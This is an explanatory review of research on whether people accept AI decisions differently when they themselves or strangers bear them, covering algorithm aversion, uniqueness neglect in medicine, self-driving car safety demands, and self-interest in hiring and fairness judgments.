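# Do people accept AI authority differently over insiders than over outsiders?

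## How acceptance of AI decisions is measured, and for whom

AI authority is an AI system's power to make, or largely settle, decisions that bind people, such as who gets a job, a benefit, a hospital bed or a prison term. Psychologists, economists and political scientists study whether people accept this authority, mostly through surveys and experiments that compare an AI's decision with a human's. Acceptance depends on the task, the system and the human alternative. It may also depend on whether the decision affects the respondent, people close to the respondent, or strangers. This matters politically because automated decisions are often defended by citing public support, and the people who support a system may not be the ones subject to it.

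Suppose a welfare office uses an AI to decide housing-benefit claims. The system checks each application against tax records and grants or refuses the money, and a caseworker steps in only on appeal. A claimant whose rent is due this week wants to know whether the system will account for the change in her hours last month. Her neighbour has never claimed but knows several people on the street who do. A taxpayer elsewhere in the country, who will never claim, thinks mainly about cost, fraud and delay. If a pollster asked all three whether an AI may decide benefit claims and averaged their answers, the average would hide the differences between them. Those differences may be large, and Dong and colleagues have surveyed claimants and non-claimants to find out whether they are.

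The *bearer* of a decision is the person or group it applies to. Insiders are the respondent and the respondent's own group, and outsiders are everyone else. So the claimant judges a decision about herself, the taxpayer judges one about strangers, and the neighbour probably judges one about her own group, though a researcher would have to check that she sees it that way.

A study also gives each participant a role. A *decider* chooses who or what will make the decision, a *bearer* lives with the result, and an *observer* judges from outside. The neighbour and the taxpayer are both observers. If the taxpayer became head of the welfare office and chose between the AI and a team of caseworkers, she would be a decider, but the bearers would still be strangers to her. A study can therefore change the participant's role separately from who bears the result, but many experiments change both at once.

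### Aversion and appreciation

Much of the research descends from two sets of experiments on forecasting. In neither did anyone rule on anyone's claim.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School to play a business-school admissions officer. Participants used eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, to forecast how the applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they did, some saw the model's results, some saw both side by side, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then moved on to ten more forecasts, each worth a dollar if it was within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or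 the model's would determine their bonus for all ten.

The model beat the humans in all five studies. People who had watched it work were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person after the same mistake. The pattern also appeared in a study where the human alternative was another participant instead of oneself, so vanity about one's own judgment cannot fully explain it.

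*Algorithm aversion* originally meant preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as good. Later authors broadened the term. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) collected about two dozen definitions. Some require that people reject an algorithm they know is better, while others cover any dislike of algorithms, including dislike that might be sensible. A claimant who refuses an AI because she thinks it makes more mistakes than a human is averse only under the broader definitions.

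Four years later came a result that looked like the opposite. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds (the man weighed 164). Only the label differed: some read that an algorithm had produced the figure, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The measure was weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person travels:

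weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 143, hears advice of 163 and moves to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 points toward the advice, so their weight on advice is 0.45. That was the average when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 when it was labeled as human. Logg and colleagues found the same pattern when people forecast songs' chart positions and when they predicted whether two strangers would find each other attractive. They use the term *algorithm appreciation* for giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected participants to give less weight to the algorithm's advice.

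The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not yet seen the model's performance preferred the model or were indifferent. Aversion appeared after participants saw the model make errors, and the 2019 experiments did not show participants any errors.

In one of their 2019 experiments, Logg and colleagues let 403 people tie a bonus to either an algorithm's estimate or a human's. When the human estimate came from another participant, 88% chose the algorithm; when it was their own, 66% did. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, but people trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. The experiment doesn't show whether people accept algorithms differently for themselves than for others, because the choice affected the participant's own bonus in both groups.

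A more awkward problem for both traditions is that whether people favour the AI can depend on a few words describing the advisers. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, ran nearly the same experiment twice. Every suggestion was the participant's own first answer shifted by a small random amount, so no adviser was better than any other. In one version, the advisers were an AI and a fellow online worker, both described as having outscored most earlier participants, and people moved further towards the AI (0.57 of the distance, against 0.45). In the other, the human advice was said to come from a group of experienced experts and the algorithm was said to pool online workers' answers, and people moved further towards the humans (0.58 against 0.45). The samples were small, 47 and 36 people after Hou and Jung screened out careless answers. But their survey of earlier work shows the same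 pattern. Studies that found aversion mostly compared an algorithm with a physician or a financial expert, while studies that found appreciation mostly compared it with other participants.

Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, compare responses to AI and to humans using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large, and negative values here mean that people favour the human. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average of −0.21. Their posted result tables, headed *Descriptive Statistics*, give an average of −0.27 where the human was an expert and 0.01, effectively zero, where the human was not. Aversion also shrank from −0.42 in work published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in work published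 since 2020. They estimate that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to 0.78, so the average is a poor guide to any particular decision. For social welfare, the domain of the benefits example, the average was −0.40, based on only 15 effects.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It sorts the studies by whether the AI seemed more capable than a human at the task and whether the task seemed to need attention to the individual. People tended to prefer the AI when it seemed more capable and individual attention seemed unnecessary (*d* = 0.27), and otherwise tended to prefer the human (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan explains that coders rated capability and the need for individual attention, so the ratings may not match what participants believed.

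The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to physical robots, while Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for disembodied algorithms. Neither team sorted its effects by who was affected by the decision, so we can learn almost nothing from their averages about whether people accept AI decisions differently for insiders and outsiders.

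Recent experiments keep the dispute open. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, set out to separate two reasons for rejecting an algorithm's work: believing that it is worse, and disliking it whatever its quality. In her model,

aversion = *w* × (μ<sub>H</sub> − μ<sub>A</sub>) + (c<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>H</sub>)

The μ terms are a person's beliefs about the average ability of humans and algorithms, and the c terms measure how unpleasant the person finds accepting work from each. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the evidence about the particular piece of work improves, because someone who can see that an answer is right doesn't need general beliefs about who tends to be right. Any aversion that fades as the evidence improves therefore came from beliefs, and any that remains however good the evidence gets is distaste.

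In March 2025 Antoniou asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct, and paid them 50 pence for each correct verdict. Everyone saw the same answers, but some read that economists had written them, some read that AI chatbots had, and a control group read nothing about the source. She expected aversion to AI on the questions that called for judgment and found none. On the questions with clear mathematical answers, the ratings of economists and chatbots were equivalent within a margin of 1.5 on a scale from −5 to +5. That margin is wide, and with fewer than 70 people in each group the study could have missed a mild dislike of AI. The null result is still informative, because aversion to AI tends to appear when it is compared with experts such as academic economists.

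Other recent work does find resistance to AI advice. In the two experiments of *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than advice from a human, and in one of the two they also agreed with the AI's advice less on difficult cases. A 2026 paper, *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, describes resistance to AI advice as "neither universal nor stable", which is about right. A general dislike of algorithms, if it exists, is small and shrinking. Because this baseline keeps changing, measuring whether acceptance depends on who bears the decision takes a more careful comparison than either research tradition was designed to make.

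### The self-other gap

The quantity of interest is how much more, or less, acceptable AI is relative to a human when others bear the decision than when the respondent does. With A for acceptance on some fixed scale, the self-other gap is

G = [A(AI, others) − A(human, others)] − [A(AI, self) − A(human, self)]

Here is the benefits case with invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Invented figures | AI decides | Human decides | AI minus human |
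| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Others bear the decision | 55 | 60 | −5 |
| The respondent bears the decision | 40 | 60 | −20 |

G is −5 − (−20), or 15. The AI scores 5 points below the caseworker when it rules on other people's claims and 20 points below when it rules on one's own. People in this example prefer the caseworker in both rows, so a positive G does not mean that they want AI for others. A negative G would mean that people are relatively more open to AI in their own case, and a G of zero would mean that the comparison does not depend on whose case it is. Replacing "self" with "own group" gives the matching measure for groups.

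Calculating G requires all four numbers, because the two AI ratings alone do not determine it. If a pollster asks only about the AI and gets 55 for others and 40 for self, the 15-point gap does not by itself show that people are warier of AI in their own case. They may be fussier about *any* decision on their own rent. If they would have given the caseworker 75 for others and 60 for self, G is (55 − 75) − (40 − 60), which is zero, and the gap has nothing to do with AI. If they would have given the caseworker 50 for others and 60 for self, G is 25.

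Experiments more often make the opposite omission, comparing the AI with a human but keeping the bearer fixed. For example, claimants might score the AI at 40 and the caseworker at 60. This would show that claimants prefer the caseworker by 20 points, but not whether taxpayers feel the same about claims that are not theirs. The experiments of Dietvorst, Logg, Antoniou and their colleagues all have this design, so they can measure aversion and appreciation but not G.

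The way researchers collect the four numbers affects the results. A single question asking people to choose between an AI and a human can replace separate questions about each, as long as people answer it for both kinds of bearer. Asking the same people about both deciders tends to produce more aversion to AI than asking separate groups. Zehnle and colleagues report −0.38 with the same people and −0.19 with separate groups, and Qin and colleagues also found stronger appreciation of AI with separate groups. Values of G from studies with different designs are therefore hard to compare directly.

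### What can pass for a gap

Even when a study reports all four numbers, the difference may be due to something other than whether the decision falls on an insider or an outsider. Five confounds recur: the participant's role, the stakes, whether the outcome is good or bad for the person judging it, how expert the human decision-maker is said to be, and whether the choice is hypothetical or real.

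The participant's role is easy to overlook. In *The Effects of Situational and Individual Factors on Algorithm Acceptance*, Utz, Wolfers and Göritz asked 1,127 German adults to imagine themselves as either the person making a decision or the person affected by it. The difference between roles was significant only in the most morally loaded scenario, the distribution of ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. There, people were more willing to get a first assessment from an algorithm as the physician than as the patient, according to *Algorithms Aid Decision Making During Pandemic*, a press release from Utz's institute in Tübingen, IWM. This is not clear evidence of a positive G, because the two roles differ in who has the power to decide as well as in who bears the result. Perhaps people accept AI more readily for others, or when they hold the power to use it, or when it can take some of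 the blame. A cleaner test would make every participant an observer and change only whose ventilator is at issue.

The stakes also tend to feel higher when the decision is about oneself, because one's own rent matters more to a person than a stranger's. Filiz and colleagues isolated the effect of seriousness by keeping the odds fixed. Each of 143 students played a business owner who had to assign a service to an algorithm with a 70% chance of success or to human experts with a 60% chance, and earned €4 if the service succeeded. Despite the worse odds, 49% picked the humans when the service was driving passengers, reading medical scans or assessing criminal files, compared with 29% when it was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. If seriousness alone can have that large an effect, a study that compares "your cancer scan" with "other people's scans" may be partly measuring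 seriousness. It is unsettled how general the effect is. Filiz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Renier and others that varied the damage done by an algorithm's error and found no effect on aversion, and in the pooled data of Zehnle and colleagues the difference between high and low stakes could be chance.

Outcome favourability is whether a decision benefits or harms the person judging it. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) lists it among the established influences on how consumers react to algorithms, citing a 2022 paper by Yalcin and colleagues. In the benefits case, a survey might tell claimants that the AI has refused them but tell taxpayers only that the AI processes claims. The claimants, unlike the taxpayers, would then be reacting partly to a refusal.

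Differences in how the human decision-maker is described can also distort the comparison. A scenario about oneself may mention "your caseworker", which suggests somebody who knows the file, while the scenario about others mentions "an official". The reversal Hou and Jung found shows that such wording can change the direction of a result as well as its size.

What people say about AI decisions can differ from how they act on them. Of the 440 effects in the data of Zehnle and colleagues, 67 came from measured behaviour and 21 from field settings. Aversion was slightly weaker for behaviour than for stated attitudes, though the difference could be chance. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was also weaker for behaviour, so it is unclear which way hypothetical answers err. The experiments that paid people mostly paid for good forecasts or correct verdicts, and no participant stood to lose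 a benefit. Studying people who could lose one is difficult because researchers can randomly assign people only to imagine being claimants, and real claimants differ from taxpayers in income, experience of officials and much else.

Most of this evidence also concerns systems far weaker than those of late 2026. Dietvorst and colleagues tested a statistical model. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists no article later than 2022, Zehnle and colleagues' data end in 2023, and the chatbots behind Antoniou's answers included ChatGPT-3 and Google Bard. In her model's terms, the findings on beliefs about ability are probably out of date, while those on plain distaste may be less so. G should stay accurate longer than simple approval figures, because a general rise in trust raises A(AI, others) and A(AI, self) together and cancels out. It cancels only if people extend the new trust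 to their own case, and someone can believe that an AI is right about claimants on average but still doubt that it will be right about her.

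## Decisions about oneself: the belief that one's own case is unusual

The benefits claimant whose hours changed last month may accept that an AI gets most claims right but still expect it to get hers wrong. She assumes that the system fits people to the pattern of past cases, and she thinks her changed hours put her outside that pattern. She supposes that a caseworker would notice the change and ask about it. This worry that an AI will overlook what is particular about one's own case is called *uniqueness neglect*.

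In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that correctly predicts, on most evenings, whether a man will go to the cinema. If the man has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. People who distrust algorithms in their own case seem to believe that something similarly unusual about them makes the algorithm's prediction unreliable.

If people distrust AI because they believe their own case is unusual, G (the self-other gap) should be positive when the others are ordinary people. It should shrink when the AI visibly takes individual circumstances into account, or when the stranger is as unusual as oneself.

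### Tests in medicine

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) ran the main early tests in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*. They first showed that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a comparable human, and would pay less for it. One study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options with varying features so that researchers can estimate each feature's weight. Participants chose between healthcare providers that differed in type (human or automated), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). Being automated lowered a provider's score by 29.78 points on average, and type had the most weight, just ahead of accuracy and far ahead of price. But the standard deviation across participants was 52.23, so if the scores followed a bell curve, roughly 28% of participants preferred the automated provider, other things being equal.

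The researchers looked for the cause in five further experiments. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something measured in between, also suggested that worry about being overlooked accounted for the reluctance to use AI care. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because people's sense of uniqueness and their worry were measured, not randomly assigned. Someone who simply dislikes machines could score high on both worry and reluctance.

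Experiments that change what people read about the AI give better evidence. Resistance disappeared when Longoni and colleagues described the AI's care as personalised, as uniqueness neglect would predict. It also disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. Uniqueness neglect could explain that too, since a doctor might catch what the AI had missed, but so could a wish for a person to be responsible.

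The experiment that bears most directly on G varied the patient. Participants resisted AI care when they considered care for themselves, but not when the patient was an average person. This design crosses the provider with the bearer, so it supplies all four numbers that G requires, and G was positive. But participants also resisted AI care for another person with distinctive characteristics. So they thought the AI suited typical people and did not count themselves as typical, rather than simply reserving the doctor for themselves. In an article quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI*, Longoni and Morewedge write that people see AI care as "suited to treat an average patient". A gap that a pollster finds by asking about "the average claimant" might therefore vanish if the question described a particular neighbour.

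### When the AI is known to be better

In most of these experiments the human and the AI were equally accurate. Mark Pezzo and Jason Beckstead objected that readers were overlooking what happened when the AI was better. They pointed to three of the 2019 experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants compared a human provider with an alternative, either a second human or an AI, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the alternative. When the alternative was an AI with the better record, the average ratings in the six comparisons ranged from 4.64 to 5.97. Participants favoured a better AI less strongly than a better human, but they still preferred it to a worse human.

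Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI. They wrote that they had always treated the decision as *compensatory*, meaning that strength on one feature can make up for weakness on another, so a better record or a lower price could outweigh the drawback of being an AI. The two sides therefore agree about the data. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, pointed out in response that other researchers were already citing the 2019 paper as proof that people reject medical AI even when it is more accurate. They have a point about the wording, because the 2019 paper did describe participants as resisting AI that performed better, which is true only in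 the sense that they would have preferred an equally good human.

Pezzo and Beckstead also suggested that someone who feels exceptional may not believe that a published accuracy rate applies to her, because it describes other patients. If so, no improvement in the AI's record would persuade her. This problem matters more for decisions about oneself.

The critics later tested this doubt, and it seems to be wrong. Pezzo, Brooks and Beckstead (2021), in *The Compensatory Nature of Algorithm Aversion*, asked 172 people to imagine waiting to see a doctor about a suspicious mole when an AI device could diagnose it immediately. The doctor was right 90% of the time and the device 85%, 90% or 95%. People accepted the device when it was at least as accurate as the doctor, and they accepted even the less accurate device if it saved them a wait of two hours or more. Those who most feared that the device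 would overlook something about their condition were the most reluctant to use it, but they also responded more strongly to its accuracy rate. The pattern recurred among 139 people who imagined having chest pains on the way to the airport while a smartwatch reported no problem.

Contrary to the 2019 findings, a general sense of being unique did not predict people's choices about the mole (p = .61), but the specific fear that an AI would overlook something about them did. Asking about that fear comes close to asking whether people distrust the AI, so its link to their choices is less impressive than it looks.

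### Drivers who think they are better than average

Most people rate themselves above average at many things, including driving. This *better-than-average effect* can look like uniqueness neglect in another setting. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) examined how it affects the safety people demand of self-driving cars, using three studies with 4,566 people in total. In a survey of 1,745 Americans, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

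Their refusal makes sense given how safely they believe they drive. Suppose average drivers have 100 accidents over some distance. The self-driving car would have 90, and a driver as safe as the median respondent claims to be would have 34. That respondent would see the car as more than two and a half times as dangerous as her own driving, but slightly safer than the average driver. By this reasoning, she should demand a safer car for herself than for other people.

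Shariff and colleagues did not test that last step. Every question was about a ride the respondent would take, and none involved sacrificing passengers to save pedestrians. Their data also suggest that the better-than-average effect has little to do with AI. Half the respondents answered about a human driver for a ride-sharing company instead of a self-driving car. In a second survey, of 896 Americans, people who rated themselves above a given safety level were less willing to ride with any driver at that level. At three of the four levels tested, this link was stronger for the human driver than for the self-driving car.

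The third study, with 1,925 people, separated the two further. Half of them read about the better-than-average effect before rating their own driving. On average, they rated themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers, compared with the 73rd for everyone else. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not detectably less from self-driving cars. Overall, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Pride in one's own driving seems to make people demand more of any replacement, and a separate wariness seems to make them demand even more of a machine. Pride therefore lowers both A(AI, self) and A(human, self), so it mostly cancels out of G. If it lowers the human score more, as the second survey's results tentatively suggest, it makes G smaller.

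### Newer tests, and chatbots that tailor their answers

In 2019, people could easily imagine an AI provider as a machine that applied the same rule to everyone. Because a chatbot in 2026 can ask about a patient's job, medicines and history, and use the answers, uniqueness neglect should be fading if it depends on the belief that AI treats everyone alike. Recent surveys suggest that people are still reluctant to let AI make decisions that depend on personal details. It is unknown whether they are more reluctant for themselves than for others, because nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 comparison of self and others with a chatbot that can ask such questions.

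The most closely related recent experiments concern human advisers. Majumder, Jung and Ziano (2025), in *Perceived reliance on advice for others*, ran nine preregistered studies with 3,038 people, most of which compared the participant with an average person. In one study, Americans rated their own reliance on a non-expert's advice at 2.21 on average, while a separate group rated the average American's reliance at 2.77. For an expert's advice the figures were 5.05 and 5.17, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants thought other people were more naive, more conformist and less intelligent than themselves. This suggests another source of a self-other gap, since someone who says that AI advice is fine for strangers may think strangers are easily satisfied. But these participants were predicting what others would do, not judging what is acceptable for them.

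A master's student ran an experiment with 384 people that varied whether investment advice affected the participant or someone else, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Who was affected made no difference to how much weight people gave the AI's advice. One student project on investment can't settle much, but it raises the possibility that the gap between decisions for oneself and for others does not extend beyond medicine.

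*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. The meta-analysis reports a strong "human superiority effect" when people have to decide. Its distinction is close to the one between others and oneself, but not identical, because the decision-makers also have a choice to make.

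Making AI more personal still seems to help. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), a survey experiment weighted to match the US population, 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor over an AI clinic. Promising that the clinic's staff would listen to the patient's preferences, values and goals in a 45-minute interview raised the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 27%. Telling people that the AI was more accurate than specialists raised them by 48%. Listening had a smaller effect than personalised care did in the 2019 research, where personalised care removed the resistance altogether. The listening was also done by staff rather than by the AI.

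Chatbots do well when people judge only the text. Digital Health Insights describes an MIT Media Lab experiment in which participants read answers to common medical questions without knowing who had written them. They trusted accurate AI answers more than doctors' answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a review, cites a study in which evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time. The review tentatively adds that people might still prefer a physician for very case-specific advice, a difference that uniqueness neglect would produce.

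Patients make a similar distinction when they know the source is an AI. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management* (2026), half preferred AI for collecting and tracking their data, but they leaned towards health professionals for treatment decisions and personal reflection. Radiology patients surveyed for *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (2026) rated AI's usefulness and safety at an average of 3.4 out of 5, but rated dealing with an AI instead of a doctor at 1.7. These patients judged only their own care, without comparing it to anyone else's.

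Putting a doctor in charge may not remove the resistance either. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026) asked people to choose between a doctor alone, a doctor with AI and a doctor with a different aid. The doctor with AI was the least popular option for every illness, chosen by 17.9% to 21.1% of people. This seems to conflict with the 2019 finding that people accept AI in a supporting role, although choosing among three kinds of doctor is a different task from comparing a doctor with an AI.

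Surveys like these could also mislead about behaviour. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), on personalised AI advice, cites several reviews that warn against using stated trust to measure how much people rely on an AI. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), one of the few experiments with real patients, researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. These patients were less satisfied overall, found communication with their physicians less smooth and were less inclined to follow medical advice. Chatbots may thus narrow the gap between AI and human advisers in one's own case partly by lowering patients' opinion of their physicians.

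### Whether the belief is a mistake

Many people clearly overestimate how safely they drive compared with others. In the second survey by Shariff and colleagues, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, but half of all drivers cannot be in the top quarter. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (2023) reports a comparable mistake about morals. Participants underestimated how common their own moral profile was and believed that an AI would score unusual profiles less accurately, so they expected it to misjudge them.

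Medicine is harder, because there are so many ways to be unusual. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median, but almost every patient has some oddity, such as an allergy, a night job or two illnesses that seldom occur together. The oddity matters only if the AI would miss it and a human would be more likely to catch it. Some invented error rates show when it is reasonable to choose the doctor:

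| Invented error rates | AI | Doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cases (90% of patients) | 5% | 10% |
| Unusual cases (10% of patients) | 30% | 20% |
| All patients | 7.5% | 11% |

The AI is better overall, but a patient who knows that her case is unusual should choose the doctor. If she is unsure, her choice depends on *p*, the probability that her case is unusual. The doctor's error rate is 10 percentage points lower than the AI's in unusual cases and 5 points higher in the rest, so she should choose the doctor only if 10*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* is above one third. Since only one patient in ten has an unusual case, people must be overestimating *p* on the whole if most of them put it that high. Some of them would still be right, but researchers could not identify them by surveying their opinions.

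*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people, who found an algorithm's medical decisions hard to understand and overestimated how well they understood a doctor's. This could make people resist AI even if they thought their own case was ordinary. It also means that the claimant who counts on a caseworker to ask about her hours may be expecting too much of the caseworker.

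The worry about AI may, however, be well founded. *Lost in digitalization* (2026) argues that data-driven medicine can systematically disregard a patient's psychological makeup, habits and preferences, and calls this "personality neglect bias". It can harm people who belong to no disadvantaged group, so a check for discrimination could miss it. The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how often such harm occurs. A patient with a rare disease has a more concrete reason for concern if the system learned from few cases like hers. To choose between the AI and the doctor, she would need to know how often each is right about patients with her disease, rather than the AI's overall accuracy.

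## Decisions about oneself: expecting to gain or lose

A patient wants the correct diagnosis, so a more accurate judge suits her better, but a benefits claimant or a job applicant wants a favourable decision. If a tired caseworker misreads the rules in the claimant's favour, she gains from the mistake. When she compares the caseworker with an AI, she may therefore consider which is more likely to approve her claim, and that may not be the more accurate one.

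Someone looking for a favourable judge should switch to the AI if she learns that the caseworker dislikes people like her, even though the AI has become no better at noticing her changed hours. Uniqueness neglect does not predict this switch.

### Choosing the judge beforehand

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, first asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced human-resources (HR) manager would decide by personal judgment, and at the other, an AI program would decide by analysing large amounts of data. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial (4.18 on a scale from −10, where the manager is more impartial, to +10, where the AI is). Yet 76.7% wanted the manager to decide about them, and participants thought, on average, that the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job (−2.68).

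Many participants seem to have seen the AI's impartiality as a disadvantage for themselves. One said, "The machine doesn't take into account my charm". Fewer than 30 people chose the AI, and 93% of them gave its lack of bias as their reason. But the experiment doesn't show that people chose the manager because they expected better odds, since someone who prefers dealing with people might choose the manager and then feel optimistic about the choice.

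Claudy and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 369 people each considered four decisions: a hiring, a layoff, a university admission and a loan. For each decision, they chose between an AI that ignored demographic characteristics and a human who favoured people with certain ones, such as a particular race, gender, age or social class. Some participants read that they had the favoured characteristics, some that they lacked them, and some that they didn't know whether they had them.

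| The human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the participant's favour | 63% | 37% |
| Against the participant | 19% | 81% |
| Direction unknown | 37% | 63% |

Support for the AI ranged from 37% to 81% depending on whom the human favoured, even though the AI was the same in every row. The pattern was similar for all four decisions. When people did not know whom the human's bias favoured, most chose the AI, whether out of principle or caution.

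The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The question was which procedure people would prefer "if you wanted to secure" the job, loan or place, and that wording invites a strategic answer. But some participants may have hidden a preference for an official prejudiced in their favor, because it is embarrassing to admit. Participants also had a guarantee that the AI was unbiased, which real applicants don't get.

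The bias was less explicit in the last experiment, where 318 people imagined being a retail manager who had applied for a new job. Half imagined having worked at a large, prestigious store and being respected in their industry, and the other half imagined having worked at a small, insignificant store and being looked down on. They then chose whether the hiring store's current manager or an AI would interview them and make the decision. Among the respected candidates, 19.3% chose the AI, compared with 41.4% of those who were looked down on. The candidates who were looked down on also said that impartiality mattered slightly more to their choice (4.03 against 3.74 on a five-point scale).

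Expecting contempt more than doubled the demand for the AI, but most people still chose the human. Perhaps they did so because they weren't told that this manager shared the industry's opinion, and an interview is a chance to change someone's mind. Candidates without respect also felt less qualified than their competitors, so they may have been reacting to doubts about their own merit as well as to the prospect of prejudice.

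Those doubts may push people towards a human. In *OK computer*, Fumagalli, Rezaei and Salomons (2022) ran two experiments with real money at stake to measure how much online platform workers would pay to have a human or an algorithm evaluate them. Workers who had outperformed others preferred the algorithm, while those who had performed badly preferred the human. They saw human recruiters as more prone to error and more influenced by personal characteristics, and algorithms as more focused on task performance.

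It makes sense for a weak candidate to choose an error-prone judge. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and an AI measures performance exactly, while a human's score can be up to 20 points too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. Someone who deserves a 40 will fail with the AI but has a 25% chance of passing with the human. Someone who deserves a 60 will pass with the AI but has a 25% chance of failing with the human. The weak candidate should therefore prefer the human and the strong one the AI, even though the human in this example has no favourites.

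If this reasoning applies to the retail managers, the experiment may understate the effect of expected prejudice, because feeling underqualified would have drawn candidates towards the human interviewer while expected contempt drove them away. By the same reasoning, people who expect racial discrimination should find AI more attractive. Many of the 76.7% would also probably change their minds if they learned something unwelcome about the manager, so the share of people who dislike AI judges is not fixed.

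### Reacting to the verdict

Most claimants never choose who decides. They apply, wait and get a letter, and then what matters is how they interpret the result, not what their chances were. Before the decision, a person might want a human to make it, hoping for sympathy, and after a refusal the same person might suspect the human of prejudice. These attitudes are compatible, so experiments on choosing a decision-maker and experiments on reacting to a decision can give opposite results without contradicting each other.

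Whether an algorithm's decision favours people strongly affects how fair they think the algorithm is. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm for awarding its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The workers submitted their IDs and received a pass or a fail. Wang and colleagues assigned these results at random and told the workers so only at the end.

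Failing lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. Some workers also saw error rates that differed sharply between groups, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, which lowered their ratings by 0.41 points. A worker's own result therefore affected the rating about two and a half times as much as evidence that the algorithm treated groups unequally.

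Self-interest is the obvious explanation, but a worker who knows that her record is good and fails anyway also has some reason to think that the algorithm makes mistakes, and one of the six questions in the fairness measure was about mistakes. Most of the workers (426) had expected to pass, so a fail would have surprised them. However, failing also lowered the ratings of workers who had expected to fail, so surprise can't fully explain the effect. People with more than a bachelor's degree gave almost the same ratings whether they passed or failed, although there were only 70 of them.

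Wang and colleagues had no human decider for comparison, so their workers may have been reacting to failure in general. Choi and Chao (2024) made that comparison in *For Me or Against Me?*, which reports six experiments with 2,794 people. In one, business students in Asia imagined a dispute with a fellow intern over who deserved a job offer from the company and the credit for a project. In another, American adults imagined a dispute with a colleague over a bonus. Either an HR manager or an AI system settled the dispute, and participants rated on a seven-point scale how fair, unbiased and impartial the decider was.

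| AI's fairness rating minus the manager's | After a favourable decision | After an unfavourable decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit and job offer (177 students) | −0.23 | +0.72 |
| Bonus (421 American adults) | −0.31 | +0.53 |

The differences after a favourable decision could be due to chance, but those after an unfavourable one are unlikely to be. Losing made both the manager and the AI seem less fair, with a larger drop for the manager. Among the students, the manager's rating fell by 1.84 points and the AI's by 0.89. Among the American adults, the manager's fell by 2.35 points and the AI's by 1.51.

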